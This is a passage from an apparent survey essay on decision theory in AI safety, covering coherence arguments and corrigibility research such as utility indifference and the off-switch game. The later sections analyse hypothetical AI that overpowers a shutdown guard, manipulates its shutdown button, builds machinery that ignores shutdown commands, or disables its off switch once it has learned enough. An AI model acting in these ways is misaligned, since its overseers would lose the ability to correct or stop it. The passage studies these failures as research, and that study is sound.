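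Critics of FDT can accept much of this. MacAskill already distinguished the best act from the best kind of person to be, and *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* grants that something like FDT may describe the dispositions people should want. However, Soares and Fallenstein had shown that an agent who starts with CDT has reason to change only how it responds to predictions made after the change. The July proposal also covers predictions made before it. Its author thinks this hardly matters for people, because nobody has yet predicted them in enough detail. The proposal also leaves the question of counterpossibles unresolved, since an agent still needs to know which other systems its commitment affects. The author doubts that the commitment view is ultimately correct and offers it mainly to help sceptics understand the advice.

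Dai thinks MIRI made a different mistake in presenting the theory. Dai (2023), in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, wrote that MIRI had "perhaps mispositioned" FDT as a clear advance. Philosophers might have taken more interest if MIRI had said that this line of work reveals problems few people had noticed. He was no longer sure that UDT, which he had invented, was even on the right track. He listed seven open problems, including these:

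- **Selfish values.** UDT has no place for a special concern for oneself, which was his point about Bomb.
- **Commitment races.** An agent can gain by committing itself before its rivals do, which may push all of them to commit before they have thought things through.
- **Human ignorance.** An AI that can read its own code can treat its similarity to other agents as a mathematical question. Humans cannot read theirs, so it is unclear how they should reason about such links.

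Kocurek's paper gives Dai's view some support. Kocurek rejects FDT's conclusions but found a problem in it worth working on, which led to a useful distinction between agents who know their own algorithm and agents who don't. But the one paper on FDT that reached a leading journal presented the theory as an improvement on its rivals and left out updatelessness, the source of several of Dai's puzzles. MIRI never tried the approach Dai recommends, so there is no way to tell whether referees would have preferred it.

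## Coherence arguments from blog posts to philosophy journals, 2008–2026

The rival theories in the dispute over Newcomb's problem all hold that an agent should maximise expected utility, but differ on how to calculate it. Coherence arguments are meant to show why a capable AI would maximise expected utility at all. Omohundro gave an early version in a 2007 paper and repeated it in *The Basic AI Drives* in 2008, claiming that a system that doesn't maximise expected utility has "vulnerabilities" that lead it to waste resources. Yudkowsky explained the argument for beginners in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, which he wrote for Arbital, a website of technical explanations. It was reposted on LessWrong in 2019.

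The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent that does not act as if it maximises expected utility will, in some situation, follow a dominated strategy.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI will not follow dominated strategies.
3. Therefore, sufficiently advanced AI will act as if it maximises expected utility.

Many writers then add that such an AI will have goals in the ordinary sense, seek power and resist shutdown. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah criticised this step in 2018. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, posting as EJT, criticised premise 1. Later that year, the philosopher Adam Bales criticised both premises and the further step in *Philosophical Studies*.

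### A cent for every swap

The simplest demonstration concerns a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. On Arbital, Yudkowsky charges the diner for only one swap, but if each preference is worth a cent, a seller can charge for all three:

| Offer | Slice the diner now holds | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Mushroom | $1.00 |
| Pineapple for mushroom, 1 cent | Pineapple | $0.99 |
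| Onion for pineapple, 1 cent | Onion | $0.98 |
| Mushroom for onion, 1 cent | Mushroom | $0.97 |

The diner ends up with the original slice and three cents less. Refusing every offer would have been better, so accepting them is a dominated strategy. Any consistent ranking of the toppings would prevent the loss, and the argument gives no reason to prefer one ranking over another.

Another of Yudkowsky's examples is a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible. He can buy a dialysis machine for $100,000, which will save three lives, or a liver for $1,000,000, which will save one. If he buys only the liver, he could switch to the machine, save two more lives and have $900,000 left over. If no such switch is possible, his choices will look as if he puts a single price on a life, even if he has no price in mind. The exception is where a project is too big for his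 remaining budget.

For choices under risk, Yudkowsky adapts a problem from the economist Maurice Allais:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $1 million for certain | 90% chance of $5 million |
| Gamble 2 | 50% chance of $1 million | 45% chance of $5 million |

Most people choose A in gamble 1 and B in gamble 2. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that *u*($1 million) > 0.9 × *u*($5 million). Halving both sides gives 0.5 × *u*($1 million) > 0.45 × *u*($5 million), which contradicts the second choice. These preferences violate the independence axiom, because gamble 2 amounts to a coin toss between gamble 1 and nothing.

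Yudkowsky turns this into a loss by adding a switch that starts at A. A coin toss will decide whether the player gets nothing or plays gamble 1 with the option the switch shows. Before the toss, the player faces gamble 2 and so pays a cent to move the switch to B. If the toss leads to gamble 1, the player pays another cent to move it back to A, and has spent two cents to return the switch to where it started.

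In a note, Yudkowsky called these examples "more like intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist", rather than proofs. He thought the real argument was the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, but didn't know how to reduce it to a simple demonstration. He also accepted that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation. Part of his claim was that a powerful AI will seem coherent to people if they cannot catch it wasting its resources, even if it is not coherent.

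### An egg, an album and a missing dollar

The pizza example depends on circular preferences. A harder case for the argument is an agent with incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of options unranked. Thornley imagines an agent choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. The agent has no preference between them, and adding or removing a dollar does not create one.

Call the egg A, the album B, and the egg with a dollar taken away A−. The agent prefers A to A−, but does not rank B against either. It starts with A:

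1. Someone offers B for A. The agent has no preference, so it may accept.
2. The same person offers A− for B. Again the agent has no preference, so it may accept.

If the agent accepts both offers, it holds A− when it could have kept A. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested this money pump in 1997, and Johan Gustafsson discussed it in his book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). Unlike the diner, the agent can refuse either offer without acting against its preferences.

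Thornley therefore proposes a rule that the agent never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. After giving up A for B, the agent refuses A− and keeps B, the album. The agent is no worse off by its own standards, because it never preferred A− to B.

Thornley also argues that the rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences. He assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which offers are coming, and that it can work out what it will do later. Such an agent would turn down A for a choice between B and C only if at least one of them was no worse than A. Suppose the rule then excludes B because B is worse than A, so the agent must take C. This goes against its preferences only if C is worse than B. But then C would also be worse than A, and the agent would not have turned down A for two worse options.

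A reader found a problem with the rule when chance is involved. If an agent turns down X for a better gamble, loses, and is then offered a slightly worse version of X, the rule forbids accepting it, even if it is much better than what the agent now has. Thornley agreed, and limited the rule to cases where the agent has learned nothing new since turning X down.

### Shah's twitching robot

Shah, then a researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, had raised a different objection in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. He granted that a superintelligent AI would look like an expected utility maximiser, but pointed out that everything else does too. For example, a robot that only twitches perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to each moment when it does what it was going to do anyway, and 0 to doing anything else. Nobody can money-pump this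 robot, yet it has no goals in the ordinary sense.

The same construction works for any pattern of behaviour. One commenter, who had co-written an earlier paper that used it, added the condition that after the agent first departs from the pattern, its utility must stay at 0 forever. Otherwise, the agent might depart once to collect more utility later, for example by avoiding shutdown.

Shah's construction works because the utility function covers whole histories, including what the agent does. By the same reasoning, the diner loses nothing by paying three cents if they prefer a history of three paid swaps to a quiet meal. We can therefore predict little about an agent's behaviour from the coherence argument unless there is some limit on what the agent can value.

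Shah thought people would probably build AI with goals, but he thought this conclusion needed separate evidence about what people want and how they build AI. In a later comment, he imagined an AI that could predict everything with certainty. Probabilities would not matter for such an AI, and the axioms would require little more than transitive preferences. He thought it would be strange if transitivity alone implied that the AI would kill everyone.

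Shah's post was a candidate in LessWrong's first annual review, and even a critical reviewer accepted the mathematics. That reviewer thought Yudkowsky had meant a weaker claim, that expected utility is the right way to model an agent that already has goals. Shah replied that readers had come away with the stronger claim, whatever Yudkowsky had intended.

Other readers tried to limit the possible utility functions. One suggested that the functions should depend only on states of the world, not on the agent's actions. Shah asked why an AI should have such preferences, since any reason given would be the extra premise he was asking for. Another reader argued that most arbitrary patterns of behaviour would require a look-up table larger than the universe, so any AI people could build would have more structure. Shah answered that a twitching robot is easy to build.

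Grace (2021) defended a weaker claim in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. Her argument starts with an agent that already has something like preferences. If its inconsistencies make it lose things it values, it has a reason to become more coherent. One critic replied that we still have to infer the agent's preferences from its behaviour, which brings back Shah's problem.

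Shah later found that the philosopher James Dreier's paper *Rational Preference* already contained basically all the technical content of his post. Philosophers had known for decades that describing outcomes very finely can make the axioms trivial. The forum discussion applied this point to a specific argument about AI.

### What the theorems prove

Thornley thought the mistake in premise 1 had gone uncorrected for more than a decade, although anyone could have found it by looking up the theorems. He went through the ones that writers on AI most often cite:

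| Theorem | What it establishes | Why it does not establish premise 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey | Agents whose preferences satisfy certain axioms act as if they maximise expected utility | It does not mention dominated strategies |
| Dutch book theorems | Agents whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss | They restrict beliefs, not preferences |
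| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | It does not cover preferences |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated only if it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

The last row is the most damaging, because Yudkowsky had named the complete class theorem as the real argument. The theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes completeness, which is one of the things a coherence argument is supposed to prove. Thornley traced the error to Omohundro's 2007 paper, which also overlooked completeness.

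Gustafsson's book might seem to fill the gap, since it defends each axiom with a money pump. Thornley replied that Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness, so they all depend on the one argument he rejects. For completeness, Gustafsson starts from Chang's example and reasons roughly like this:

1. Swapping A for B and then B for A− is irrational.
2. An irrational series of choices must include at least one irrational choice.
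3. Choosing A− over B is not irrational, because the agent doesn't prefer B, and options it can no longer reach are irrelevant.
4. So the first swap was the irrational choice.

From this, Gustafsson builds another money pump, in which an agent that avoids such irrational choices must take a loss. Step 3 depends on a principle called decision-tree separability, under which only the options still open to an agent affect what it may rationally choose. An agent following Thornley's rule also considers options it has turned down. Gustafsson might call this irrational, but anyone using his argument to predict what an AI will do would have to show that a capable AI will ignore its past choices.

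Philosophers had argued about this before. In 1990 Edward McClennen defended resolute choice, in which an agent makes a plan and follows it even if the agent later prefers something else. A resolute player in the Allais example pays one cent to move the switch to B and then leaves it there. Gustafsson argues against resolute choice in a section of his book. Thornley's rule is easier to accept because an agent following it sticks to an earlier choice only when it has no present preference against doing so.

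### The replies to Thornley

The most common complaint was about the title. One commenter called it plainly wrong, since the theorems exist and are relevant to coherence. He compared it to denying that there are impossibility theorems about voting because their assumptions do not always hold. He also doubted that the people Thornley criticised believed anything as strong as the claim Thornley attacked. Thornley did not mind how others used the term "coherence theorem", as long as they stopped saying that any theorem established premise 1. The quotations in his appendix mostly support him. In *The Basic AI Drives*, for instance, Omohundro says that an "expected utility" theorem shows that only systems with vulnerabilities fail to maximise expected utility.

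Yudkowsky offered in the comments to supply the missing proof. He would money-pump anyone with circular preferences, and if an agent had no preference between two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped complete a cycle. He wrote that this, combined with the complete class theorem, gave at least one coherence theorem and so refuted the claim in the post's title. Thornley answered that an agent following his rule would refuse the last swap. Yudkowsky then asked for an example of what such an agent would do, and compared the argument to pointing at a rock, which nobody can exploit because it wants nothing. Thornley described the agent's preferences again, but they did not resolve the disagreement.

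Another reader explained that an example is hard to give because an agent that remembers what it has turned down will look more and more as if it has complete preferences. Once it has given up the egg for the album, it must treat the album as better than the egg without the dollar. Thornley accepted that after a wide enough variety of choices the agent would have to act as if its preferences were complete, though this might take a very long time or never happen.

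One commenter got a larger concession from Thornley on transitivity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but has no ranking of A and C. Offered only A or C, it will sometimes take C. Suppose that after taking C it could also pay a cent to swap C for B, and another to swap B for A. It can foresee ending up with A and two cents less, so it takes A at the start, even if A costs a cent. Thornley said he was inclined to call it irrational to pay to avoid C because of the extra options, although the agent never follows a dominated strategy. He had also become less sure that an AI would know in advance which trades people would offer it, which his defence of such agents assumes.

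The same commenter suggested that an agent with transitive but incomplete preferences acts as if it had picked one utility function at random from a set. Statisticians had already proved related results. Nau showed in *The shape of incomplete preferences* (2006) that without completeness, a standard set of axioms leads to a set of expected utilities instead of a single one. Dropping completeness therefore leaves much of the theory in place. Another reader argued that agents with a single utility function might still be the simplest kind, and so the kind people would end up building. Thornley thought this could well be right, but he mainly wanted to reject the claim that an AI that starts with incomplete preferences will probably become an expected utility maximiser later.

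### Bales in Philosophical Studies

Bales's *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* was the first article in a special issue on AI safety, and one of the issue's editors announced it on LessWrong. Bales reconstructs the argument with three premises:

- **Exploitability:** for each of the four axioms, an agent that violates it will accept some series of trades that guarantees a loss.
- **Avoidance:** AI at least roughly as capable as humans will not be exploitable in this way.
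- **Informativeness:** knowing that such an AI acts as if it maximises expected utility helps us predict what it will do.

He rejects all three, at least as stated. Exploitability fails because nobody has found a suitable money pump for continuity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but prefers B for certain to any gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C. Suppose also that it prefers A minus a penny to B. The agent will then pay the penny to avoid any risk of C, whether 10%, 0.1% or one in a billion. It has not accepted a certain loss, because the penny buys some protection from a real danger, though the trade may look foolish. An AI that treated the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad might behave this way.

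Thornley had put most weight on completeness, but Bales discusses that axiom in a note. He suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds for his purpose, which is to model how an AI behaves rather than how it actually makes decisions. But he doesn't argue for this, so the article doesn't settle the forum's main dispute about premise 1.

Bales argues that an AI may not avoid money pumps, because the protection may not be worth the effort. It helps only if someone knows the AI's preferences, wants to exploit them and can offer the right trades. Such a person could also use lies, threats or better information, which work equally well on an agent with perfectly coherent preferences. Full coherence takes a great deal of computation, and developers could put that effort into making the AI more useful instead. Bales points out that company boards often decide by majority vote, which can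 produce circular preferences, but companies still survive in competitive markets.

An AI might also have a reason not to make its successor coherent. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and builds a successor that consistently prefers A to C. The successor will pay to swap C for A, even though the first AI prefers C.

Informativeness fails for the reason Shah gave. Bales's trader pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. The trader may value a banana most at one time, a carrot at the next and an apple at the last. To predict an AI's behavior, we need to know something about its goals. Bales suggests studying systems built with current methods, or arguing that capable agents tend to have fairly simple utility functions.

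He keeps a weaker version of the argument, in which pressure to make AI competent will push it towards coherence, especially in common situations where someone might exploit it. We could still treat continuity as a simplifying assumption and use expected utility as one model among several. Grace had defended a similar view, and Yudkowsky had already limited his claim to what human observers would notice.

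Bales acknowledges these debts, citing Omohundro, several of Yudkowsky's pieces, Shah, Grace, Thornley and a LessWrong comment. He also cites an unsigned Arbital page, which he suspects Yudkowsky wrote. Bales and Thornley, both philosophers, knew of each other's work before publication, since Thornley had asked Bales for comments on his post and received the draft article in return. The article's main additions are the case against continuity, the downsides of avoiding exploitation and the argument about successors. It also separates objections that forum writers had often conflated.

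One reader on LessWrong thought Bales should have said more about the observer's side of the argument. A weak chess player may have no better way to predict a strong one than to expect good moves, even though the strong player makes mistakes. Similarly, expected utility could be people's best model of an AI whose errors they cannot spot.

### Petersen's rule for whole plans

Thornley's rule also has a gap, because it only forbids choosing something worse than an option the agent has already turned down. Suppose the agent holds the egg and can swap it for the album, then swap the album for the egg plus a dollar. Under the rule, the agent may refuse the first swap, and it then ends up with only the egg when it could have had the egg plus a dollar.

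Sami Petersen (not the Petersen who wrote on ethical superintelligence) closed this gap in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a formal treatment posted in August 2023. He was responding to the forum writers John Wentworth and David Lorell, who had argued that incomplete preferences lead agents into dominated strategies. His rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, compares whole plans. At each point, the agent can pick any plan that is acceptable by its current preferences, unless another such plan beat it at an earlier stage. In the example, keeping the egg is not acceptable, because the plan that ends with the egg and a dollar is better.

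Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. He proved that his rule is enough for this, and he did not need full transitivity. The agent's preferences only have to avoid cycles that include a strict preference. The proof covers three ways of planning:

- **Naive:** the agent makes a new plan at every step. The result holds as long as the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it.
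- **Sophisticated:** the agent works backwards from what it expects to do later. The result holds without that restriction, even in a version of the transparent Newcomb's problem.
- **Resolute:** the agent keeps to its first plan, so it never follows a plan that looked worse at the start. Petersen notes that forum writers discuss an informal version of this as updatelessness.

He then asked whether the rule would gradually complete an agent's preferences, a worry he calls trammelling. He and Eric Chen argue that it will not if the agent knows which choices are coming. They compare the agent to a mule with no preference between hay and water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will stop, but it was free to choose either.

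The problem is more serious when the agent meets choices it had never considered. Petersen proved that if these choices bring no new outcomes, the agent stays as free as before. If they do bring new outcomes, its earlier decisions can restrict it, but only up to a limit. Suppose each option is either the egg or the album, plus some amount of money. The agent can rank options with the same item by the money, but it can never rank an egg option against an album option. However many choices it faces, it can still pick arbitrarily between the best egg option and the best album option.

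A couple of months after the post appeared, one commenter objected that Petersen had defined the problem away. The commenter argued that the agent picks a plan at the start and then acts as if its preferences were complete, so all the trammelling happens at once. The objection matters because Thornley wanted to use incomplete preferences to design an AI that would accept being shut down, and the people overseeing it would be affected by what it actually did, whatever it might have chosen instead. Petersen's theorems show that incomplete preferences need not lead to dominated strategies, but leave open whether the resulting behaviour is safe.

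### Constraints that no payoff can outweigh

A coherence argument also assumes that the agent judges its choices only by their outcomes. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, proposes training AI to treat some acts, such as killing, as forbidden however much good they would do. The AI rounds the expected seriousness of its violations, so that a small enough risk counts as zero. If acts tie after rounding, it chooses between them by expected value.

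An agent like this cannot be an expected utility maximiser. In Barrington's example, Ronnie is aiming a revolver at Amber, with one of its 100 chambers loaded. If the loaded chamber is next, pulling the trigger will kill her, but not pulling it will cause many other deaths. If it isn't, pulling the trigger will only frighten her. Ronnie would have a duty not to pull if he knew the loaded chamber was next, and no reason to pull if he knew it wasn't. But he does not know, the 1% risk of killing her rounds to zero, and pulling might save many lives, so he should pull. This violates the sure-thing principle, which is closely related to independence.

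Barrington accepts that such an agent will sometimes choose an outcome it considers less valuable, but he argues that it doesn't lose by its own standards, because it cares about its duties as well as about outcomes. He also doubts that training would remove the constraints. Developers could punish the AI for taking a forbidden risk even when the result was good, so obeying the constraint would earn more reward than breaking it. This reply works only if developers can specify the constraints precisely, and Barrington himself expects an AI to look for loopholes in them.

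### Free dollars and training, 2025–2026

In a comment on Thornley's post, Yudkowsky had added that an agent also follows a dominated strategy if it passes up free money. A recent argument in the journal Analysis bears on this claim. Suppose a coin toss decided which of two closed boxes holds the egg and which holds the album, and someone then adds a dollar to the right-hand box. The two boxes still offer the same chances of the egg and the album, so the dollar seems to favor the right-hand box. But however the coin landed, the agent is comparing an egg with an album, and the dollar does not settle that comparison. Some philosophers conclude that the agent may take either box.

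In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) argue that the agent must prefer the box with the dollar. They rely on stochastic dominance, the principle Wilkinson used to defend fanaticism. If they are right, an agent with incomplete preferences can still be rationally required to take free money in cases like this. Gustafsson thinks rationality requires complete preferences, but this argument does not depend on that view.

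On the forum, Shah's objection is still in dispute. In one recent exchange under his post, a defender of the coherence argument said that reinforcement learning rewards AI for later results, so it should remove any liking for going round in circles. Another commenter replied that this was a perfectly good argument, but that it supplied the premise Shah had said was missing. The reason to expect AI to care about outcomes then comes from how developers train it, not from the axioms. A May 2026 post that links to Petersen's result is titled *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all*.

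Other forum writers now put less weight on coherence. One commenter argued that it is probably a serious mistake to treat doubts about whether the first very capable AI will be coherent as a good reason not to worry about AI. The commenter called the mistake understandable, because LessWrong's arguments for AI risk had emphasised coherence and had probably conflated different meanings of the word.

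## Corrigibility and the off-switch game, 2010–2025

If the instrumental convergence thesis is right, a capable AI will usually have an incentive to resist shutdown. From 2010, researchers in Oxford and at MIRI looked for a utility function that would remove this incentive. For more than a decade, work on the problem appeared mainly on forums and in computer science venues.

### Armstrong's detonator

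In *Utility indifference* (2010), Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, imagined a guard with a detonator, ready to destroy an AI if it tried to seize power. A clever AI would stop the guard first, so Armstrong proposed changing its utility function to make it value an explosion as much as success.

He tried the idea on LessWrong readers in *AI indifference through utility manipulation*. In his example, an AI that overpowers the guard before seizing power fails 2% of the time. If it ignores the guard, its plan is simpler and fails 1% of the time, but the guard then presses a button. The button starts a quantum measurement, which sets off the explosives with probability *p*. Suppose that *p* is 0.99 and that the AI values power at 100 and both failure and an explosion at 0:

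- Overpower the guard: 0.98 × 100 = 98
- Ignore the guard: 0.99 × 0.01 × 100 ≈ 1

The AI overpowers the guard. But if its designers raise the value of an explosion to 100, ignoring the guard has an expected value of 0.99 × 100 = 99, so a power-seeking AI will leave the guard alone and almost certainly blow up.

In practice, nobody would know how much the AI valued power. Armstrong's general rule therefore pays the AI whatever it loses by the explosion. For each possible world *w* in which the explosives go off, the new utility is

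*v*(*w*) = *u*(*w*) − *U*(*E*₁) + *U*(*E*₀).

Here *u* is the original utility function. *E*₁ and *E*₀ are the worlds with and without an explosion that share the same history up to the measurement, and *U* is their average utility. Worlds without an explosion keep their old values. The AI's expected utility is then the same whatever the result of the measurement, and its designers can apply the rule without understanding *u* in detail.

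The condition about shared history answers an objection from Bostrom. Armstrong first considered averaging over all worlds. Suppose there are four equally likely worlds, two without an explosion, worth 2 and 0, and two with an explosion, both worth 0. The correction adds 1 to each explosion world, which makes the averages equal. But if the AI learns that the second world in each pair is impossible, no explosion is worth 2 and an explosion is worth 1, so the AI is no longer indifferent to the detonator.

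Some readers doubted that an AI's utility function would be a separate piece of code that anyone could edit. Another reader pointed out that the corrected AI would act as if it were certain the explosion would not happen, and Armstrong agreed. This reader expected such an AI to seem cooperative anyway until it could survive every other countermeasure.

One critic described an agent that is indifferent to dying and buys a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of gaining 99 and a 99% chance of losing 1. The ticket's expected value is zero. But if the agent arranges to die whenever it loses, it survives only if it wins, so the correction seems to give it 99 for dying as well. Armstrong replied that his rule covered only the quantum measurement, which the agent could not tie to the lottery. The critic accepted this and apologised for not reading the formal part carefully.

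### Five requirements for a shutdown button

The word "corrigible" came from Robert Miles, who suggested it in a Facebook comment in May 2014. MIRI released a paper on the subject that October, and it appeared at a workshop of AAAI, a large AI conference, in January 2015. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, whose other authors were Yudkowsky and Armstrong, asked at least four things of a corrigible agent:

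1. It tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it as it changes itself or builds other agents.

They thought it was a mistake to add penalties for deception to an agent that already had a reason to deceive, because the agent would look for ways of misleading people that the penalties did not cover. They compared this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element.

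"Corrigibility" makes the problem manageable by studying an agent with a shutdown button. The agent acts, the programmers either press the button or leave it, and the agent acts again. The task is to combine a utility function for the agent's normal work, *U*ₙ, which may contain mistakes, with another, *U*ₛ, that rewards shutting down.

The simplest combination gives the agent a fixed reward *R* for shutting down after a press. Suppose that normal work is worth 100, that the programmers will press the button with probability 50%, and that the agent can move this probability by ten percentage points at a cost of 1 to its normal work:

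- Leave the button alone: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × *R*
- Make a press less likely: 0.6 × 99 + 0.4 × *R*
- Make a press more likely: 0.4 × 99 + 0.6 × *R*

If the shutdown reward *R* is below 94, the agent tries to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed, and if *R* is above 104, it tries to get the button pressed. It might even do harm so that the programmers become alarmed and press it. The safe range narrows towards 100 as manipulation gets easier. A fixed reward can also become outdated, because an agent that wins a lottery, for example, then has more to lose by shutting down.

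Soares and colleagues therefore tested a version of Armstrong's correction that depends on the agent's first act, *a*:

- No press: *U* = *U*ₙ
- Press: *U* = *U*ₛ + *f*(*a*), where *f*(*a*) = E[*U*ₙ | no press; *a*] − E[*U*ₛ | press; *a*]

In the example, leaving the button alone is now worth 100 whether or not anyone presses it, while influencing it is worth 99, so the agent will not give up any value to change the chance of a press.

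### How the correction fails

The correction also pays the agent for damage to its own shutdown system. Suppose that the agent is writing software for heavy machinery. Making the machinery obey shutdown commands costs 1, so normal work is worth 99 with obedient machinery and 100 without it. After a press, *U*ₛ is 10 if the machinery stops and −1,000 if it does not:

| | No press | After a press |
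|---|---|---|
| Obedient machinery | 99 | 10 + 89 = 99 |
| Disobedient machinery | 100 | −1,000 + 1,100 = 100 |

The agent builds the disobedient machinery, and would do so no matter how small the saving or how large the damage. Soares and colleagues say that Armstrong's own version avoids this failure but still makes agents act as if they had false beliefs.

The correction can also lead an agent to press its own button. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss has an expected value of 5. If the agent builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The expected value given no press is then 10, and the correction gives the agent 10 after a press too. The agent builds the arm because it then gets 10 however the coin lands.

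This closely resembles the lottery objection that Armstrong had answered in 2010. His answer depended on a measurement whose odds the agent could not influence, so it no longer worked once a button the agent could press replaced the measurement. Soares and colleagues compared the agent's reasoning to evidential decision theory, quoting David Lewis's complaint about "managing the news". They suggested that some form of counterfactual reasoning might repair it.

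| Requirement for the utility function | Does the corrected function meet it? |
|---|---|
| The agent shuts down after a press | Yes |
| It has no incentive to prevent a press | No: it would remove a device that presses the button on good news |
| It has no incentive to cause a press | No: it would build the arm |
| It builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands | No: it would not pay even a tiny cost for this |
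| It otherwise pursues its normal goal | Yes, but as if no press will ever come |

The last two requirements conflict. An agent that behaves exactly like a normal maximiser before the shutdown button is pressed will not use any resources to keep its shutdown system working. An agent that preserves the system "at all costs" might waste vast resources checking it. Soares and colleagues concluded that the problem was "wide-open" and that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation. A later forum post, *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, proved a related result, that no agent can robustly and coherently satisfy both a weak form of indifference to shutdown and a condition on how it ranks acts that make shutdown equally likely.

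Research on indifference nevertheless continued. Armstrong and a co-author (2017) explained that indifference is appealing because a simple change to an agent's rewards can secure a safety feature that is hard to define directly, even if nobody fully understands the rewards. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports one practical result, variants of standard learning algorithms that do not learn to prevent interruptions.

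### The off-switch game

A Berkeley group that included the computer scientist Stuart Russell thought an agent should have a positive reason to keep its off switch working. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) gave the agent the goal of satisfying a human's preferences but left it unsure what those preferences were. The paper appeared the next year at IJCAI, a large AI conference.

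In the game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the act and let the human decide. Russell later illustrated it with a hotel booking, and the philosopher Sven Neth works through the numbers in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025). An assistant, Rob, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob estimates that the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely. So there is a 60% chance that she would like it, and if she does, it is worth 30 on average.

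- Book without asking: 10
- Do nothing: 0
- Ask Alice: 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18

Rob asks, because Alice will veto the booking in just those cases where it would be bad for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this holds generally. If *V* is the value of the act to the human, and she approves it exactly when *V* is not negative, the gain from deferring over the robot's best alternative is the smaller of

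P(*V* > 0) × E[*V* | *V* > 0] and P(*V* < 0) × E[−*V* | *V* < 0].

For the hotel these are 18 and 8, and the gain is 18 − 10 = 8. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the act could be either good or bad. If Rob is 90% sure that Alice will like the hotel, with values spread evenly from −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so Rob still asks but gains only 0.5 by doing so.

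Unlike in the indifference approach, the robot learns something about its goal when the human presses the switch. If she pressed it at random, waiting for her would never beat the better of the robot's other two options, acting immediately or switching itself off.

The theorem holds only if the human decides well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to nursery school, where the car should not let the toddler switch it off. They also analysed the case of a human who sometimes makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. The robot's incentive to defer grows with its uncertainty about what the human wants and shrinks as the human becomes less reliable. A robot that is certain what the human wants will defer only if the human never makes a mistake. Designers cannot simply make the robot more uncertain, because a robot with too little confidence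 in its judgements is less useful. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which grew out of a workshop in MIRI's MIRIx series, extended the analysis to any beliefs the robot might hold and any pattern of human error.

### When the robot has learned enough

Soares and colleagues had already considered and rejected uncertainty about the goal in 2015. They described an AI that must maximise people's inner satisfaction but does not know what satisfies them. It would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. The AI is unsure about the facts but not about the rule it uses to interpret them, so its programmers cannot correct a mistake in that rule.

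Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops the objection. An AI that defers to people because they know more about its goal would do even better to learn the goal by watching them, and would then have no reason to defer. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only which colour that is.

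Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had admitted part of this. In their game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. They wrote that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide for itself. A forum reply, *Updated deference is not a strong argument*, argued that the objection should not count heavily against the approach. A commenter answered that uncertainty gives no corrigibility once the AI has taken in all the evidence. Designers must still specify a way of learning that leads the AI to the right values, and many researchers had hoped corrigibility would protect against mistakes in doing so.

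Computer scientists reached similar conclusions in their own venues. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey 2017) showed that programming errors in the agent's model of possible rewards can remove its incentive to obey. Carey wanted guarantees that rested on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small verified module. Other researchers thought a robot should sometimes disobey people who are making a mistake. *Human Control* (2023) lists four conditions under which such an agent provably shuts down when it should. They include that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows everything the human has observed. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) cites the Arbital page alongside the conference papers.

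### Neth's reply in Philosophical Studies

Neth brought the dispute to a philosophy journal with an article forthcoming in Philosophical Studies, according to his February 2025 preprint. He grants that it makes sense to describe AI with decision theory and asks what happens when each of the theorem's assumptions fails.

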